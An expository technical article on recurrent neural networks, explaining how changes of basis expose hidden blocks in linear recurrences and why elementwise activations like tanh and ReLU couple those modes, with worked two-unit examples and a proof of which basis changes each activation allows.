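# Elementwise activation functions and changes of basis in recurrent networks

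## Recurrent networks, changes of basis and hidden blocks

A recurrent neural network is a model for sequences, such as text, speech or a series of measurements. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and at every time step computes a new list from the old one and the current input. The simplest version has the form

h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + U x(t) + b), y(t) = C h(t).

Here h(t) holds one number for each of n units, x(t) is the input and y(t) is the output. The recurrent matrix W carries the state from one step to the next, and its entry in row i and column j is the weight from unit j to unit i. The matrix U feeds the input to the units, b gives each unit a constant offset, and the readout matrix C forms the outputs as weighted sums of the unit values. Training usually adjusts all of these. In reservoir computing, which *ParalESN* (Pinna, Lagomarsini and colleagues, 2026) extends, W and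 U keep their random starting values and training changes only the readout.

The elementwise activation function φ takes a single number. The network applies it to each unit separately, so a unit's value after the step depends only on the total input to that unit. Two common choices are the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, and the rectified linear unit, ReLU. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that maps every number into the range between -1 and 1. It is almost straight near zero and almost flat far from it, and it is odd, meaning that tanh(-v) = -tanh(v). ReLU returns v when v is positive and 0 otherwise. It has no upper limit, is not odd, and has a kink at zero where its two straight pieces meet. An input of 3 gives about 0.995 under tanh and 3 under ReLU, and an input of -3 gives about -0.995 under tanh and 0 under ReLU.

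### Blocks in the unit coordinates

Some recurrent networks consist of smaller networks running side by side. Suppose that units 1 to 3 have no weights to or from units 4 and 5. Then W consists of a 3×3 block and a 2×2 block with zeros everywhere else, and because φ acts on each unit separately, it adds no connection between the two groups. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, write this out for any number of blocks: each group has its own recurrent matrix and its own rows of U and b, and stacking the groups' states gives the full hidden state. The groups' states evolve independently, but the groups may still receive the same input, and the readout may add their states together.

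If the units are in an unhelpful order, the zeros are scattered across W and the pattern is visible only after reordering the units. A block that appears after reordering the units, without mixing them, is a *coordinate block*. The states in which every unit outside one group is zero form a *coordinate subspace*.

Most recurrent matrices have no zeros, so reordering the units cannot reveal separate blocks. A dense matrix can still have independent parts if each part is a combination of units.

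### Similarity transformations and the linear case

The n unit values are one set of coordinates for the state in n-dimensional space. Any n linearly independent vectors form another basis, and the matrix P with these vectors as its columns is invertible. If h is the vector of unit values, then h = Pz, where z = P⁻¹h holds the state's coordinates in the new basis. The linear map W becomes P⁻¹WP in these coordinates, because P converts z into unit values, W acts on them, and P⁻¹ converts the result back. Replacing W by P⁻¹WP is called a *similarity transformation*, and it leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

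Now let φ be the identity, so that the network is linear, and leave out b, which transforms in the same way as the input term. The update is h(t+1) = W h(t) + U x(t). Multiply both sides by P⁻¹ and insert PP⁻¹, which is the identity matrix, in front of h(t):

P⁻¹h(t+1) = (P⁻¹WP) P⁻¹h(t) + P⁻¹U x(t).

Since P⁻¹h is z, this is

z(t+1) = P⁻¹WP z(t) + P⁻¹U x(t), y(t) = CP z(t).

The result is another linear recurrent network, with recurrent matrix P⁻¹WP, input matrix P⁻¹U and readout CP. In *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024) use this derivation with the eigenvectors of W as the columns of P, which makes the new recurrent matrix diagonal. As they point out, any linear layer applied to the state can absorb P, so the network can still represent the same functions, while each new unit needs one recurrent weight instead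 of n. Almost every matrix can be diagonalized this way if the new coordinates may be complex numbers.

Suppose that P⁻¹WP is block-diagonal with blocks M₁, M₂ and so on. The vector z then splits into parts, and the equation for part k contains only M_k, part k itself and the input. The linear network is therefore a set of independent subsystems, although W may have no zero entries. A *hidden block* is a block of P⁻¹WP that is not visible in W because it mixes several units.

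The smallest interesting example has two units and the matrix

W = [[1, -0.5], [-0.5, 1]].

Each unit keeps its own value and subtracts half of the other's. Every entry is non-zero, and swapping the units changes nothing. But multiply W by (1, 1) and the result is (0.5, 0.5); multiply it by (1, -1) and the result is (1.5, -1.5). These two vectors are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5. With them as the columns of P, the new coordinates are

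z₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and z₂ = (h₁ - h₂)/2,

and the matrix P⁻¹WP is diagonal, with 0.5 and 1.5 on the diagonal. The component of a state along one eigenvector, or within one block, is a *mode*. Here there is a sum mode and a difference mode, and without input they obey z₁(t+1) = 0.5 z₁(t) and z₂(t+1) = 1.5 z₂(t). Neither appears in the other's equation. Started from h = (1, 0), the linear network runs as follows.

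| Step | h₁ | h₂ | z₁ (sum mode) | z₂ (difference mode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | -0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.25 | -1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.75 | -1.625 | 0.0625 | 1.6875 |

Unit 1 keeps the same value for one step and then begins to rise, which is hard to explain from its own history. The modes are simpler, since the sum of the two units halves at each step and their difference grows by half. The change of basis also applies to inputs and outputs. An input that drives both units equally, with U = (1, 1)ᵀ, becomes P⁻¹U = (1, 0)ᵀ and reaches only the sum mode. A readout of unit 1 alone, with C = (1, 0), becomes CP = (1, 1), which adds the two modes.

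An *invariant subspace* is a subspace that the state never leaves once it is in it. In the linear example without input, the lines h₁ = h₂ and h₁ = -h₂ are both invariant. *Decoupling* is a similar but stronger property, because it requires the state to split into parts that each evolve independently of the others. For example, under the matrix [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]], a state on the first axis stays on it, so that axis is invariant, but the second coordinate affects the first at every step. No change of basis removes this influence, because the matrix has only one eigenvector direction.

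One-way influence of this kind also occurs in nonlinear networks. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag consider a network with two groups of units. The second group drives the first but receives nothing back from it, and only the second group feeds the output, so deleting the first group does not change the output. Their activation function is odd and therefore maps 0 to 0, so with no input, the second group stays at zero if it starts there. The first group's coordinate subspace, where the second group is zero, is therefore invariant, but the groups are not decoupled because the second still drives the first.

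### Reasons to look for blocks

Blocks reduce the amount that a person has to understand at once. A dense network of 128 units has 16,384 recurrent weights, and any of them may affect any unit within a few steps. If the same dynamics split into 64 blocks of two, there are only 256 weights to read, and each pair can be studied on its own. Cai and colleagues describe two kinds of small block in a linear network. A real eigenvalue λ between -1 and 1 gives a memory that shrinks by the factor λ per step, while a complex pair gives a 2×2 block that rotates and shrinks the state, producing a damped wave. Finding such a block in a forecasting model shows how long its memory lasts and, if it produces a wave, the wave's period. A computer can also run separate blocks in parallel.

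Neuroscientists hope that blocks correspond to separate computations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, start from models in which a few latent variables drive the recorded activity of many neurons. The singular value decomposition, the usual way of extracting those variables, returns orthogonal directions, which need not evolve independently. Splitting the latent space into single independent dimensions is too restrictive, because contrast in an image might need only one dimension but texture is likely to need several that interact. They therefore look for groups of dimensions that are entangled within each group but independent between groups. Each group then has its own sub-circuit of connections, for example one for the stimulus and another for the animal's choice.

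A model can fit the data well without recovering these groups. In a test on synthetic data, Li and colleagues simulated 20 neurons from two independent three-dimensional systems. All the models reconstructed the activity about equally well, with an R² near 0.85. But a measure of statistical dependence between the groups, which is zero for full independence, was about 0.86 for the standard low-rank network and 0.13 for the version trained to separate the groups. The true variables scored about 0.1. For linear latent dynamics, Li and colleagues could also impose block structure directly on the latent recurrent matrix, but they describe this method as theoretically valid only when φ is the identity.

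A network can be hard to interpret in the unit basis even when all its weights are available. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) studies networks trained to repeat a sequence. The input "3141" produces a pattern of unit activity that is difficult to relate to the computation, but the paper reports that writing the recurrent matrix in another basis reveals the stored variables and their interactions.

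### Rewriting a system and keeping its form

Two claims about changes of basis are easy to confuse, because in a linear network both are true.

The first is that any system can be written in new coordinates without changing its behaviour. This holds for every activation function. Substituting h = Pz into the standard form gives

z(t+1) = P⁻¹φ(WP z(t) + U x(t) + b), y(t) = CP z(t),

and from matching starting states the outputs agree with the original's at every step. The change need not even be linear. The essay *coordinate free interpretability theory* makes the point for layered networks: transform the state by any reversible function, undo the transformation before the next layer, and the overall behaviour is the same. *Dimension reduction in recurrent networks by canonicalization* (2020) treats the matter more generally, through maps between state spaces that give different realisations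 of one and the same input/output system.

So much freedom makes the first claim easy to satisfy. The essay points out that with unrestricted coordinates one can always make the layer functions sparse, so finding them sparse gives no information about the network. The same worry applies to blocks. If the new update rule can be arbitrarily complicated, a matrix with neat blocks inside it does not make the system simple.

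The second claim is that the rewritten system is again a network of the same form, z(t+1) = φ(W̃ z(t) + Ũ x(t) + b̃), with a simpler matrix W̃. To obtain this with W̃ = P⁻¹WP, one has to move P through the activation function. Writing WP as P(P⁻¹WP), and likewise for the other terms, turns the rewritten update into P⁻¹φ(Pv), where v = P⁻¹WP z(t) + P⁻¹U x(t) + P⁻¹b. The outer P⁻¹ and the inner P cancel if

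φ(Pv) = Pφ(v),

that is, if changing basis and applying φ give the same result in either order. When φ is the identity this is true for every P. With tanh or ReLU it fails for most P.

Published derivations treat this step differently. Elelimy and colleagues assume the condition when they extend their linear result to a general φ, and conclude that the equivalence probably holds only for linear recurrence. Cai and colleagues instead write an approximation sign and say that equality does not hold in general for nonlinear activations. They use the block-diagonal version to motivate a new architecture, ParaRNN, made of small networks in parallel. Because ParaRNN's blocks are built in, they are not evidence that a dense tanh network contained them.

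*Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) studies a recurrence with no nonlinearity in the state and freely changes its basis, for example to divide 216 dimensions into 27 that the readout uses and 189 that it ignores. The paper then remarks that "this change of basis is not possible for other RNN architectures", since the nonlinearity acts differently in different bases. Taken literally, that is too strong, because any recurrent network can be rewritten in a new basis. The remark is right in a narrower sense, since for other architectures the result is not guaranteed to be a network of the same kind.

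In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag recall from control theory that every invertible matrix T turns a linear system with matrices (A, B, C) into another, (T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B, CT), with the same input/output behaviour from the zero state. Apart from degenerate cases, any two linear systems of the same size with the same behaviour are related by such a T. For the nonlinear networks they study, only finitely many T are possible.

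### Slopes and Jacobians

A matrix describes how a nonlinear network's update responds to small changes around a given state, although no single matrix describes the whole update. This matrix is the *Jacobian*, which contains the first derivatives of the update with respect to h(t). Let v = W h(t) + U x(t) + b be the units' current inputs, and let the *slope matrix* D be the diagonal matrix of the derivatives φ′(v₁), …, φ′(vₙ). By the chain rule, the Jacobian equals DW, which is W with each row i multiplied by the slope φ′(vᵢ). For tanh these slopes lie between 0 and 1, and for ReLU each is either 0 or 1, except at vᵢ = 0, where ReLU has no derivative.

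In the two-unit example with tanh and current inputs of 0 and 1, the slopes are 1 and about 0.42, and the Jacobian is approximately [[1, -0.5], [-0.21, 0.42]]. A small change in the state affects the state several steps later through the product of the Jacobians along the way. Albertini and Sontag work this out for a slightly more general network in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*. In a linear network every factor in the product is W, so one P brings them all to block form, whereas with tanh or ReLU the factors share W but differ in D.

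## What happens to the blocks when the activation is tanh or ReLU

A tanh or ReLU network also has a description in mode coordinates, and its recurrent matrix becomes block-diagonal there just as in the linear case. Start from the rewritten update z(t+1) = P⁻¹φ(WP z(t) + U x(t) + b), and let Λ = P⁻¹WP be the block-diagonal matrix. Then WP = PΛ. Inserting PP⁻¹ in front of U and b makes P a common factor inside the activation:

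z(t+1) = P⁻¹φ(P(Λ z(t) + P⁻¹U x(t) + P⁻¹b)).

This equation is exact for every φ and every invertible P. Call the vector in the inner brackets s. It holds the inputs to the modes, and each block of s depends only on the same block of z and on the external input, as in the linear network. The rest of the step is the map from s to P⁻¹φ(Ps). P combines the mode inputs into unit inputs, φ acts on each unit, and P⁻¹ converts the result back into modes. For mode k this gives

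z_k(t+1) = Σᵢ (P⁻¹)ₖᵢ φ(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ sⱼ).

If φ is the identity, the double sum equals s_k. With tanh or ReLU it usually does not, because each unit's input contains several modes and φ acts on their total. So the transformed network's matrix is block-diagonal, but its activation, P⁻¹φ(P·), mixes the blocks. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) calls the unit axes the activation basis. A few changes of basis, such as reordering the units, keep φ elementwise, but a P that mixes units generally does not.

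### One step of the two-unit network

In the two-unit example without input or bias, the sum mode receives u = 0.5 z₁ and the difference mode receives v = 1.5 z₂. Unit 1 then receives u + v and unit 2 receives u - v, so the next modes are

z₁(t+1) = [φ(u + v) + φ(u - v)]/2 and z₂(t+1) = [φ(u + v) - φ(u - v)]/2.

If the sum mode evolved independently, two states with equal sum modes would still have equal sum modes one step later. The states (0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, 0) can test this, because both have a sum mode of 0.4 but their difference modes are 0 and 0.4.

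| State | Inputs to the units | Next sum mode, linear | Next sum mode, tanh | Next sum mode, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.2 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 and -0.4 | 0.2 | 0.142 | 0.4 |

The linear network passes the test. In the tanh network, the second state is 28% lower than the first, because tanh reduces 0.8 to 0.664 but changes -0.4 only to -0.380, which lowers the average of the two units. ReLU doubles the average here, because it keeps the 0.8 and replaces the -0.4 with 0.

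The sum mode also affects the difference mode. The state (0.4, -0.4) has the same difference mode as (0.8, 0) but a sum mode of zero. With tanh, the next difference mode is 0.537 for (0.4, -0.4) and 0.522 for (0.8, 0). With ReLU, the values are 0.3 and 0.4. These comparisons show that the sum and difference modes do not evolve independently. Some other change of variables might still split the network, and ruling that out requires a more general test.

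Cai and colleagues motivate ParaRNN with an approximation that moves P outside the activation, which amounts to applying φ to each mode input separately. For the same example, (0.8, 0) with tanh, this gives tanh(0.2) = 0.197 and tanh(0.6) = 0.537, whereas the true modes are 0.142 and 0.522, so the sum mode is 39% too large. The approximation also depends on the lengths of the eigenvectors, which make no difference in a linear network. The columns of P used here have length √2. With columns of length 1, the approximation gives 0.195 and 0.488 after conversion back to the same units. The error doesn't affect ParaRNN's own forecasts, but it would matter to anyone using the approximation to extract blocks from an existing tanh network.

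### The coupling term for tanh

For small inputs, tanh(x) = x - x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 - …. Substituting u + v and u - v into the first two terms and averaging gives the next sum mode. The linear parts add up to u. The cubes add up to (u + v)³ + (u - v)³ = 2u³ + 6uv², and dividing by 6 leaves

z₁(t+1) = u - u³/3 - uv² + …

The same calculation for the difference mode gives

z₂(t+1) = v - v³/3 - u²v + ….

The terms u³/3 and v³/3 would appear even if each mode were a separate tanh unit, so they are not coupling. Because of them, the eigenvalue does not exactly predict the behavior of even an isolated block. Cai and colleagues make this point for a single unit with recurrent weight λ. The effect of its previous state on the next one is λ times the slope of φ at the current input. A slope of 1 preserves the linear rate of decay, a smaller slope makes the unit forget faster, and a slope of 0 erases its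 memory in one step.

The term uv² couples the two modes. It always pulls the sum mode towards zero, whatever the sign of the difference mode, because v is squared. For the state (0.8, 0), u is 0.2 and v is 0.6, so u³/3 is only 0.003 while uv² is 0.072. Nearly all of the deviation from the linear value therefore comes from the difference mode. The cubic formula gives 0.125, while the exact value is 0.142 because of higher-order terms.

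The two-unit tanh network also has an exact formula, which follows from the addition rules for hyperbolic functions:

z₁(t+1) = sinh(2u) / (cosh(2u) + cosh(2v)), z₂(t+1) = sinh(2v) / (cosh(2u) + cosh(2v)).

Each numerator contains one mode, but the denominator contains both. A large difference mode makes the denominator large and so suppresses the sum mode. If u is zero, the next sum mode is zero for any v, so a state on the line h₁ = -h₂ stays on it. The line h₁ = h₂ is invariant for the same reason. Both invariant subspaces of the linear network therefore remain invariant in the tanh network, but the modes are no longer decoupled.

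For a general P, the cubic part of each mode is a weighted sum of products of three mode inputs. The weight of the product sₐs_bs_c in mode k is proportional to Σᵢ (P⁻¹)ₖᵢ Pᵢₐ Pᵢ_b Pᵢ_c. With 128 units, there are 357,760 different products per mode. Symmetry can make many of the weights zero, as it did in the two-unit case, where the terms u²v and v³ cancelled in the sum mode. There is no reason to expect many cancellations when P is dense and lacks such symmetry.

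### The same test at a tenth of the scale

Dividing both states by ten gives (0.04, 0.04) and (0.08, 0). With tanh, the next sum modes are 0.019997 and 0.019926, so the discrepancy falls from 28% to about 0.4%. It falls because the coupling term in the cubic formula, relative to u, is v², which shrinks a hundredfold when the state shrinks tenfold. The measured fall is a little smaller because higher-order terms had already weakened the coupling at the larger scale.

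The modes of a tanh network's matrix are therefore most informative when activity is small. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) relies on this case to interpret trained networks. For units operating away from saturation, the paper replaces tanh with its first-order Taylor expansion, uses the eigenvectors of the recurrent matrix as coordinates, and concludes that the eigenvalues with the largest real part govern the long-term dynamics.

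A small starting state can grow, though. In the two-unit example, the difference mode initially grows by almost half at every step, and its effect on the sum mode grows with the square of the difference mode. When the tanh network starts from (0.08, 0), its sum mode after six steps is about 0.00045, 29% below the linear value of 0.000625, and its difference mode is about 0.41. The linear approximation correctly predicts that the difference mode will dominate, but it gives the wrong rate for the sum mode.

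The rapid fall from 28% to 0.4% depends on the absence of a bias, which can keep the modes coupled even at small amplitudes. Suppose unit 1 has a bias of 0 and unit 2 a bias of 1. Near the zero state, the slopes of tanh are then about 1 and 0.42, and small mode inputs u and v change the next sum mode by about 0.71u + 0.29v. The difference mode enters at first order, so shrinking the state does not reduce its relative effect. If both units have the same non-zero bias, their slopes are equal and this first-order term disappears, but v² then enters the sum mode without the factor u.

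With ReLU, making the states smaller does not reduce the relative discrepancy. The next sum modes are 0.02 and 0.04, which still differ by a factor of two. This happens because max(0, cx) = c max(0, x) for every positive c. Without input or bias, dividing the starting state by ten therefore divides the whole later trajectory by ten and leaves every relative discrepancy unchanged. Tanh is approximately linear near the origin, but ReLU has a corner there at every scale.

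### ReLU with both units active

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive. If both inputs are positive, ReLU changes neither, so the next modes are exactly u and v. In the other cases, ReLU sets one or both inputs to zero, and the next modes follow from those values.

| Active units | Condition | Next sum mode | Next difference mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | u > \|v\| | u | v |
| Unit 1 only | v > \|u\| | (u + v)/2 | (u + v)/2 |
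| Unit 2 only | v < -\|u\| | (u - v)/2 | (v - u)/2 |
| Neither | u < -\|v\| | 0 | 0 |

In the first row the modes are exactly uncoupled, while tanh gives exact agreement only for special states. However, the behavior changes abruptly at the boundary, where unit 2 becomes inactive. The next sum and difference modes are then equal, because both are h₁/2 for a state (h₁, 0).

The linear description can hold for several steps and then fail. Starting from (1, 0.9), the two-unit ReLU network moves to (0.55, 0.4) and then to (0.35, 0.125), exactly as the linear network does. The next inputs to ReLU are 0.2875 and -0.05, so it sets the second unit to zero. The sum mode is now 0.144 instead of the linear value of 0.119. The network then stays at (0.2875, 0), because W maps this state to (0.2875, -0.144) and ReLU sets the negative entry to zero. Both modes therefore stay constant, although according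 to the eigenvalues of W one should halve and the other should grow by half at each step.

This kind of failure was unavoidable from that start, because both units remain active for another step only if |z₂| is less than a third of z₁, and the ratio of |z₂| to z₁ triples at every step. Unless the difference mode is exactly zero, the state must leave the region where both units are active. Other weights and a positive bias can keep a network in that region indefinitely. If the eigenvalues were 0.25 and 0.75 and both units had a bias of 1, the state would settle at a point where both units are active, and nearby states would approach it with uncoupled modes. *Flexible Memory Networks* (2010) uses this fact to drop the threshold and treat continuous-time networks as linear near a fixed point where every neuron fires.

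A network of n units has one linear rule, plus any constant terms, for each set of active units, and the state determines which rule applies. *Hierarchical Selective Recruitment in Linear-Threshold Brain Networks, Part I* (2018) describes such a network as a switched system with 2ⁿ regions, or 3ⁿ if each unit can also saturate at an upper limit. Coordinates along the eigenvectors of W evolve independently in the region where all units are active, but they mix in most other regions. In the two-unit network, the Jacobian is [[1, -0.5], [0, 0]] when only unit 1 is active, and its eigenvalues are 1 and 0 instead of the 0.5 and 1.5 found when both units are active.

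This switching also changes how many fixed points a network can have. The linear version of the two-unit example has one, at zero. The ReLU version has infinitely many, since it leaves every state (a, 0) and (0, a) with positive a unchanged. *Pattern completion in symmetric threshold-linear networks* (2015) studies continuous-time networks that differ from a linear system only by the threshold. The linear system can have at most one stable fixed point, but these networks can have several, which makes them useful as models of memory.

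### Whether the coupling has only moved

One may object that the change of basis has moved the coupling rather than created it. The original units interact through the -0.5 entries in W, while the new coordinates interact through the activation, and the outputs are unchanged. On this view, the block-diagonal matrix is as good a description as any other.

The first part of the objection is correct, since the coupling has moved into the activation. In a linear network, however, the same P removes the off-diagonal entries and no coupling appears elsewhere, so the modes are independent. In a tanh or ReLU network, the blocks of Λ leave out some of the interaction, and a method that uses only the matrix misses that part. The linear, tanh and ReLU versions of the two-unit network all have the same W, so such a method would report two independent modes for all three, which is correct only for the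 linear network.

A change of basis can be moved into the activation without coupling the units. If P is diagonal with entries pᵢ, it only rescales the units, and the transformed activation of unit i is φ(pᵢsᵢ)/pᵢ, which still depends on sᵢ alone. *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) treats weights and activation functions as a pair that such a rescaling changes together. In its worked example, a feedforward ReLU network keeps the same output while each neuron's activation changes by that neuron's own factor. A P that mixes units usually produces an activation with several inputs per mode, which couples the modes again.

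An activation can commute with a change of basis and still couple the modes. Elelimy and colleagues give the example f(x) = c(‖x‖)x, which multiplies the whole state by a factor that depends on its length. This function is not elementwise, since the factor couples the units even in the original basis. It commutes with every orthonormal matrix, because such matrices preserve length, so one can diagonalise a symmetric W and keep f in the same form. In the two-unit example, however, the next sum mode would be u multiplied by c(√(2u² + 2v²)), which still depends on v unless c is constant.

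Researchers still commonly interpret recurrent matrices in terms of modes, and some studies then test the interpretation on the full network. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) writes the matrix in the basis of its left singular vectors. It interprets the diagonal entries as each mode's effect on itself and the off-diagonal entries as couplings between modes. For the two-unit matrix, the left singular vectors are the same as the eigenvectors, so this interpretation would show no coupling, whatever the activation. The paper then tests its interpretation by setting selected entries to zero, transforming the matrix back into neuron coordinates and simulating the network with the modified weights.

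Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, takes a similar approach with tanh networks. He uses the Schur decomposition, which writes W in an orthogonal basis with its eigenvalues in small diagonal blocks and one-way couplings above them. He then removes a group of these couplings, converts the matrix back to the original basis and reruns the network with its input and readout weights unchanged. The couplings a network could do without varied with the task and the trained solution. These simulations include the activation's mixing, so they measure what a matrix entry contributes in the working network, but they cannot remove the mixing itself because no matrix entry represents it.

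In the low-rank model of Li and colleagues, a purely matrix-based method fails when the activation is nonlinear. Without inputs and noise, and with a history of one step, the model's latent variables follow z(t+1) = Bφ(Az(t) + c) + d, where A maps them to the neurons, B maps the neurons' activity back, and c and d are constant offsets. If φ is the identity, the latent recurrent matrix is the product J = BA, and Li and colleagues can impose blocks on it by penalising the entries outside them. A nonlinear φ prevents A and B from combining into a single matrix, so "there is no J matrix" to constrain.

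We can still compute BA, but the result may mislead. Let A be the matrix P of the two-unit example and B be ΛP⁻¹. Then AB is W and BA is diag(0.5, 1.5), so a penalty on the off-diagonal entries of BA would be zero. But the latent update is z(t+1) = ΛP⁻¹φ(Pz(t)), and its two variables interact when φ is tanh or ReLU. The statistical dependence that Li and colleagues penalise in nonlinear networks can reflect interactions from either the matrix or the activation.

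## Which changes of basis an activation function allows

As shown earlier, a network keeps its form under a change of basis with matrix T if φ(Tv) = Tφ(v) for every vector v. A short proof gives all the matrices that satisfy this condition.

### Why each row has one non-zero entry

Assume that φ is continuous with φ(0) = 0 and that T is invertible. Tanh, ReLU and the identity all meet the first two assumptions. Written out for row i, the condition is

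φ(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼvⱼ) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼφ(vⱼ).

Suppose that this row has two non-zero entries, a in column 1 and b in column 2. Take any two numbers r and s, and let v have r/a as its first entry, s/b as its second and zeros elsewhere. Because φ(0) = 0, the zeros contribute nothing, and the condition becomes

φ(r + s) = aφ(r/a) + bφ(s/b).

With s = 0 this gives φ(r) = aφ(r/a), and with r = 0 it gives φ(s) = bφ(s/b). Putting both back into the equation leaves

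φ(r + s) = φ(r) + φ(s).

So φ is additive, which gives φ(3r) = 3φ(r) and therefore φ(r/3) = φ(r)/3. The same reasoning gives φ(q) = qφ(1) for every fraction q. Since φ is continuous and there are fractions arbitrarily close to every real number, φ(r) = rφ(1) for all real r, so φ is linear.

Tanh is not additive, since tanh(1 + 1) is about 0.964 while tanh(1) + tanh(1) is about 1.523. ReLU is not additive either: it gives 0 for 1 + (-1), but 1 for the two numbers taken separately. For both functions, therefore, no row of T can have two non-zero entries. An invertible matrix has no empty rows, and with one entry per row it cannot use the same column twice. T must reorder the units and multiply each of them by some number a, and row i then requires

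φ(ax) = aφ(x) for all x.

Any matrix of this kind commutes with φ, so the proof gives the complete list. The list excludes the eigenvector matrix of the two-unit example, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, -1).

For tanh, a must be 1 or -1, because as x grows without limit, tanh(ax) approaches 1 or -1 while a·tanh(x) approaches a. Both values work because tanh is odd. The allowed matrices are therefore the *signed permutations*, which reorder the units and can flip their signs but never mix two units. For n units, there are n! orders and 2ⁿ choices of sign, which makes 2ⁿn! matrices, or 8 for two units and about 10²⁵⁴ for 128. Requiring the condition only for small inputs allows no further scalings, because the cubic terms of tanh(ax) and a·tanh(x) agree only if a³ = a.

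For ReLU, every positive a works. A negative a fails at x = 1, where ReLU(ax) is 0 but a·ReLU(x) is a. The allowed matrices are therefore permutations combined with positive scaling, with one free scale factor per unit. These matrices do not mix units. For the identity activation, which is linear, every invertible T works.

The logistic sigmoid, φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), needs one more step because its value at 0 is 1/2. Setting v = 0 in the condition shows that each row of T must sum to 1. The shifted function φ(x) - 1/2 then also commutes with T and is zero at 0, so the proof applies to it. Each row therefore has a single nonzero entry, which must be 1 because the row sums to 1, so T is a permutation matrix.

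Given these lists, neither activation allows a change of basis that makes W diagonal in the two-unit example. The eight signed permutations turn W into just two matrices, W itself and [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. With ReLU, rescaling the units changes the off-diagonal entries to -0.5p and -0.5/p for some positive p. Their product stays at 0.25, so neither can be zero.

### Different matrices before and after the activation

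The condition so far puts the same matrix on both sides of φ. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* asks a more general question: for which invertible A is there an invertible B, possibly a different one, with φ(Av) = Bφ(v) for all v? A recurrent network keeps its form under this weaker condition too. Substituting h = Bz into the standard form gives

z(t+1) = φ(A⁻¹WB z(t) + A⁻¹U x(t) + A⁻¹b), y(t) = CB z(t).

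The new recurrent matrix, A⁻¹WB, is a similarity transformation of W only if A = B. Otherwise, its eigenvalues can differ from those of W.

A determines B if φ(I) is invertible, where I is the identity matrix and φ acts on every entry of a matrix. Applying both sides of φ(Ax) = Bφ(x) to the n unit vectors gives φ(A) = Bφ(I), so B = φ(A)φ(I)⁻¹. The paper proves this as a lemma and also proves that the allowed matrices A form a group, meaning that their products and inverses are also allowed.

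The extra freedom does not make it possible to mix units. When φ(0) = 0, the earlier proof still works with the entries of B multiplying φ(r/a) and φ(s/b), because setting r or s to zero removes the corresponding term. In the table of results, the tanh row follows from this argument, and the other rows come from the paper.

| Activation | Matrices A allowed before φ | Matching B after φ |
|---|---|---|
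| Identity | All invertible matrices | A |
| Logistic sigmoid | Permutations | A |
| Tanh | Signed permutations | A |
| ReLU and leaky ReLU | Permutations with positive scaling | A |
| Gaussian, proportional to e^(-x²/2) | Signed permutations | A without its minus signs |
| Power xᵈ, with d at least 2 | Permutations with any non-zero scaling | A with every entry raised to the power d |

Leaky ReLU is a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero.

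In the last row, the network's behavior does not determine the eigenvalues of W. For a single unit with h(t+1) = (w h(t))², A is a number a and B is a², so the recurrent weight becomes wa. Since a can be any non-zero number, the same behavior is compatible with every non-zero recurrent weight, and for one unit that weight is the eigenvalue. With tanh and ReLU, B always equals A, so the allowed changes of basis preserve the eigenvalues.

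The paper also proves that, for ReLU, the allowed matrices are exactly those that map the set of positive unit axes to itself. Any finite set of rays that all these matrices preserve must lie along unit axes. The activation alone therefore determines the unit basis. The paper cautiously suggests that this could justify the common practice of interpreting individual neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them.

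Its experiments use feedforward image classifiers. In one, the experimenters took a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, multiplied the inputs to one layer's activation by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. When the matrix was a permutation with positive scaling, the later layers could in principle undo it exactly, and the loss of accuracy was much smaller than for a random orthogonal matrix. In another experiment, rotating the basis reduced the share of interpretable units only where the measured layer's output came directly from a ReLU. These results support the idea that the unit basis matters in ReLU networks. A recurrent network is more constrained than the feedforward networks tested, which can have a different pair A and B in each layer. It reuses one layer at every step, so a single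 pair has to work throughout.

### All continuous elementwise activations

We can also start from a set of matrices and ask which activations commute with them. This matters for equivariant networks, where transforming the input transforms the output to match. For example, if a network outlines an object in a picture, rotating the picture rotates the outline. In *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) classify the possibilities for every continuous elementwise activation, pairing each class of activations with the largest group of matrices that commutes with the whole class. They find five kinds of pair, excluding affine functions, whose graphs are straight lines.

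Three of them are already familiar. Continuous functions in general allow only permutations, odd functions allow signed permutations, and functions that are linear on each side of zero, such as ReLU, allow permutations with positive scaling. The other two kinds lie in between. For a fixed number b greater than 1, some functions satisfy f(bx) = b f(x) without being linear on either side of zero, and they allow scaling by powers of b. If such a function is also odd, it allows sign flips as well. One example is

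f(x) = x(1 + 0.1 sin(2π log₂|x|)), with f(0) = 0.

Doubling x adds a full turn to the sine's argument, which leaves the sine unchanged, so f(2x) = 2f(x). Tripling x does not have this effect, so f(3x) is not 3f(x) in general. Functions of this kind are rare in practice and are included here to complete the list. Like tanh, they do not allow units to mix.

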